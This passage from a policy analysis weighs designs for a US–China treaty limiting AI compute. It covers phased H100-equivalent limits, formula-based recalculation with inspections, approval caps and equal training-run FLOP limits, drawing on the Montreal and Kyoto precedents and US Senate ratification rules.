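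The Montreal Protocol led every country to the same result by a known date, while Kyoto gave developing countries no date for limits of their own. The costs also differed, because companies could replace CFCs much more easily than a whole economy could replace coal and oil. The two votes do not show which difference mattered more. An AI treaty could copy Montreal's fixed dates, but not its low cost if Trump is right that strict regulation would destroy trillions of dollars of value. China would also find it hard to claim special treatment as a developing country after its own spokesman called it one of the two leading AI powers.

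A temporary difference in limits could start by giving China either more or less than the United States. The Montreal Protocol is a precedent only for giving China more, since it set looser limits for countries with less industry. China could, for example, receive extra megawatts for six years while its chips improved, and then have the same power limit as the United States. China would gain during those years if it could make enough chips. Afterwards the United States would gain if Huawei's chips were still less efficient, so Beijing would probably ask for an extension.

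The treaty could also start with a lower Chinese limit and raise it in steps:

| Year of the treaty | American limit, H100-equivalents | Chinese limit, H100-equivalents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 million | 1.25 million | 8 to 1 |
| 3 | 10 million | 2.5 million | 4 to 1 |
| 5 | 10 million | 5 million | 2 to 1 |
| 7 | 10 million | 10 million | 1 to 1 |

The United States would keep its lead for six years, and China would know when its lower rank would end. Neither could be sure that the other would comply with the treaty for the full term. Washington could withdraw in the sixth year, after getting most of the benefit, and Beijing could store undeclared chips for a rapid expansion. American senators might describe the schedule as a plan to surrender the lead, and Chinese leaders might object that six years is a long time if superintelligence could arrive sooner.

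Recalculating the limits by formula would avoid such distant promises. Inspectors could test new chips every six months and adjust each country's power or chip allowance to keep the permitted speeds equal. The owners would have to disclose every hardware change, but they could still time changes to their advantage. If Huawei doubled the speed of its chips just after a test, China could exceed the intended speed until the next one. Counting new chips from the day they were installed would close this gap, but inspectors would have to visit more often.

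Each government would also worry about who applied the formula. Senators might refuse to let an international body raise China's allowance without their consent, and Beijing would be very unlikely to accept a test controlled by American officials. The treaty could set a maximum change for each period and require both governments to approve any larger change. The country that benefited from the old figure could again veto a change, but only one above the maximum.

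Byrd–Hagel required developing countries to take on scheduled duties in the same period as industrial ones, but it did not require equal numbers. A treaty could meet that condition by limiting each training run to the same total FLOP in both countries from the first day, while letting their power allowances differ for a few years. This combination probably conflicts least with the public positions of both governments, because China would have an equal right to train large models and would accept duties as soon as the United States did. It would still require Washington to give up its lead in the largest models.

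In the United States, a treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A president could avoid that vote by making a political commitment instead, but the next president could abandon it. China would then have to admit inspectors and reveal its hardware in exchange for a promise that might last only until the next American election.
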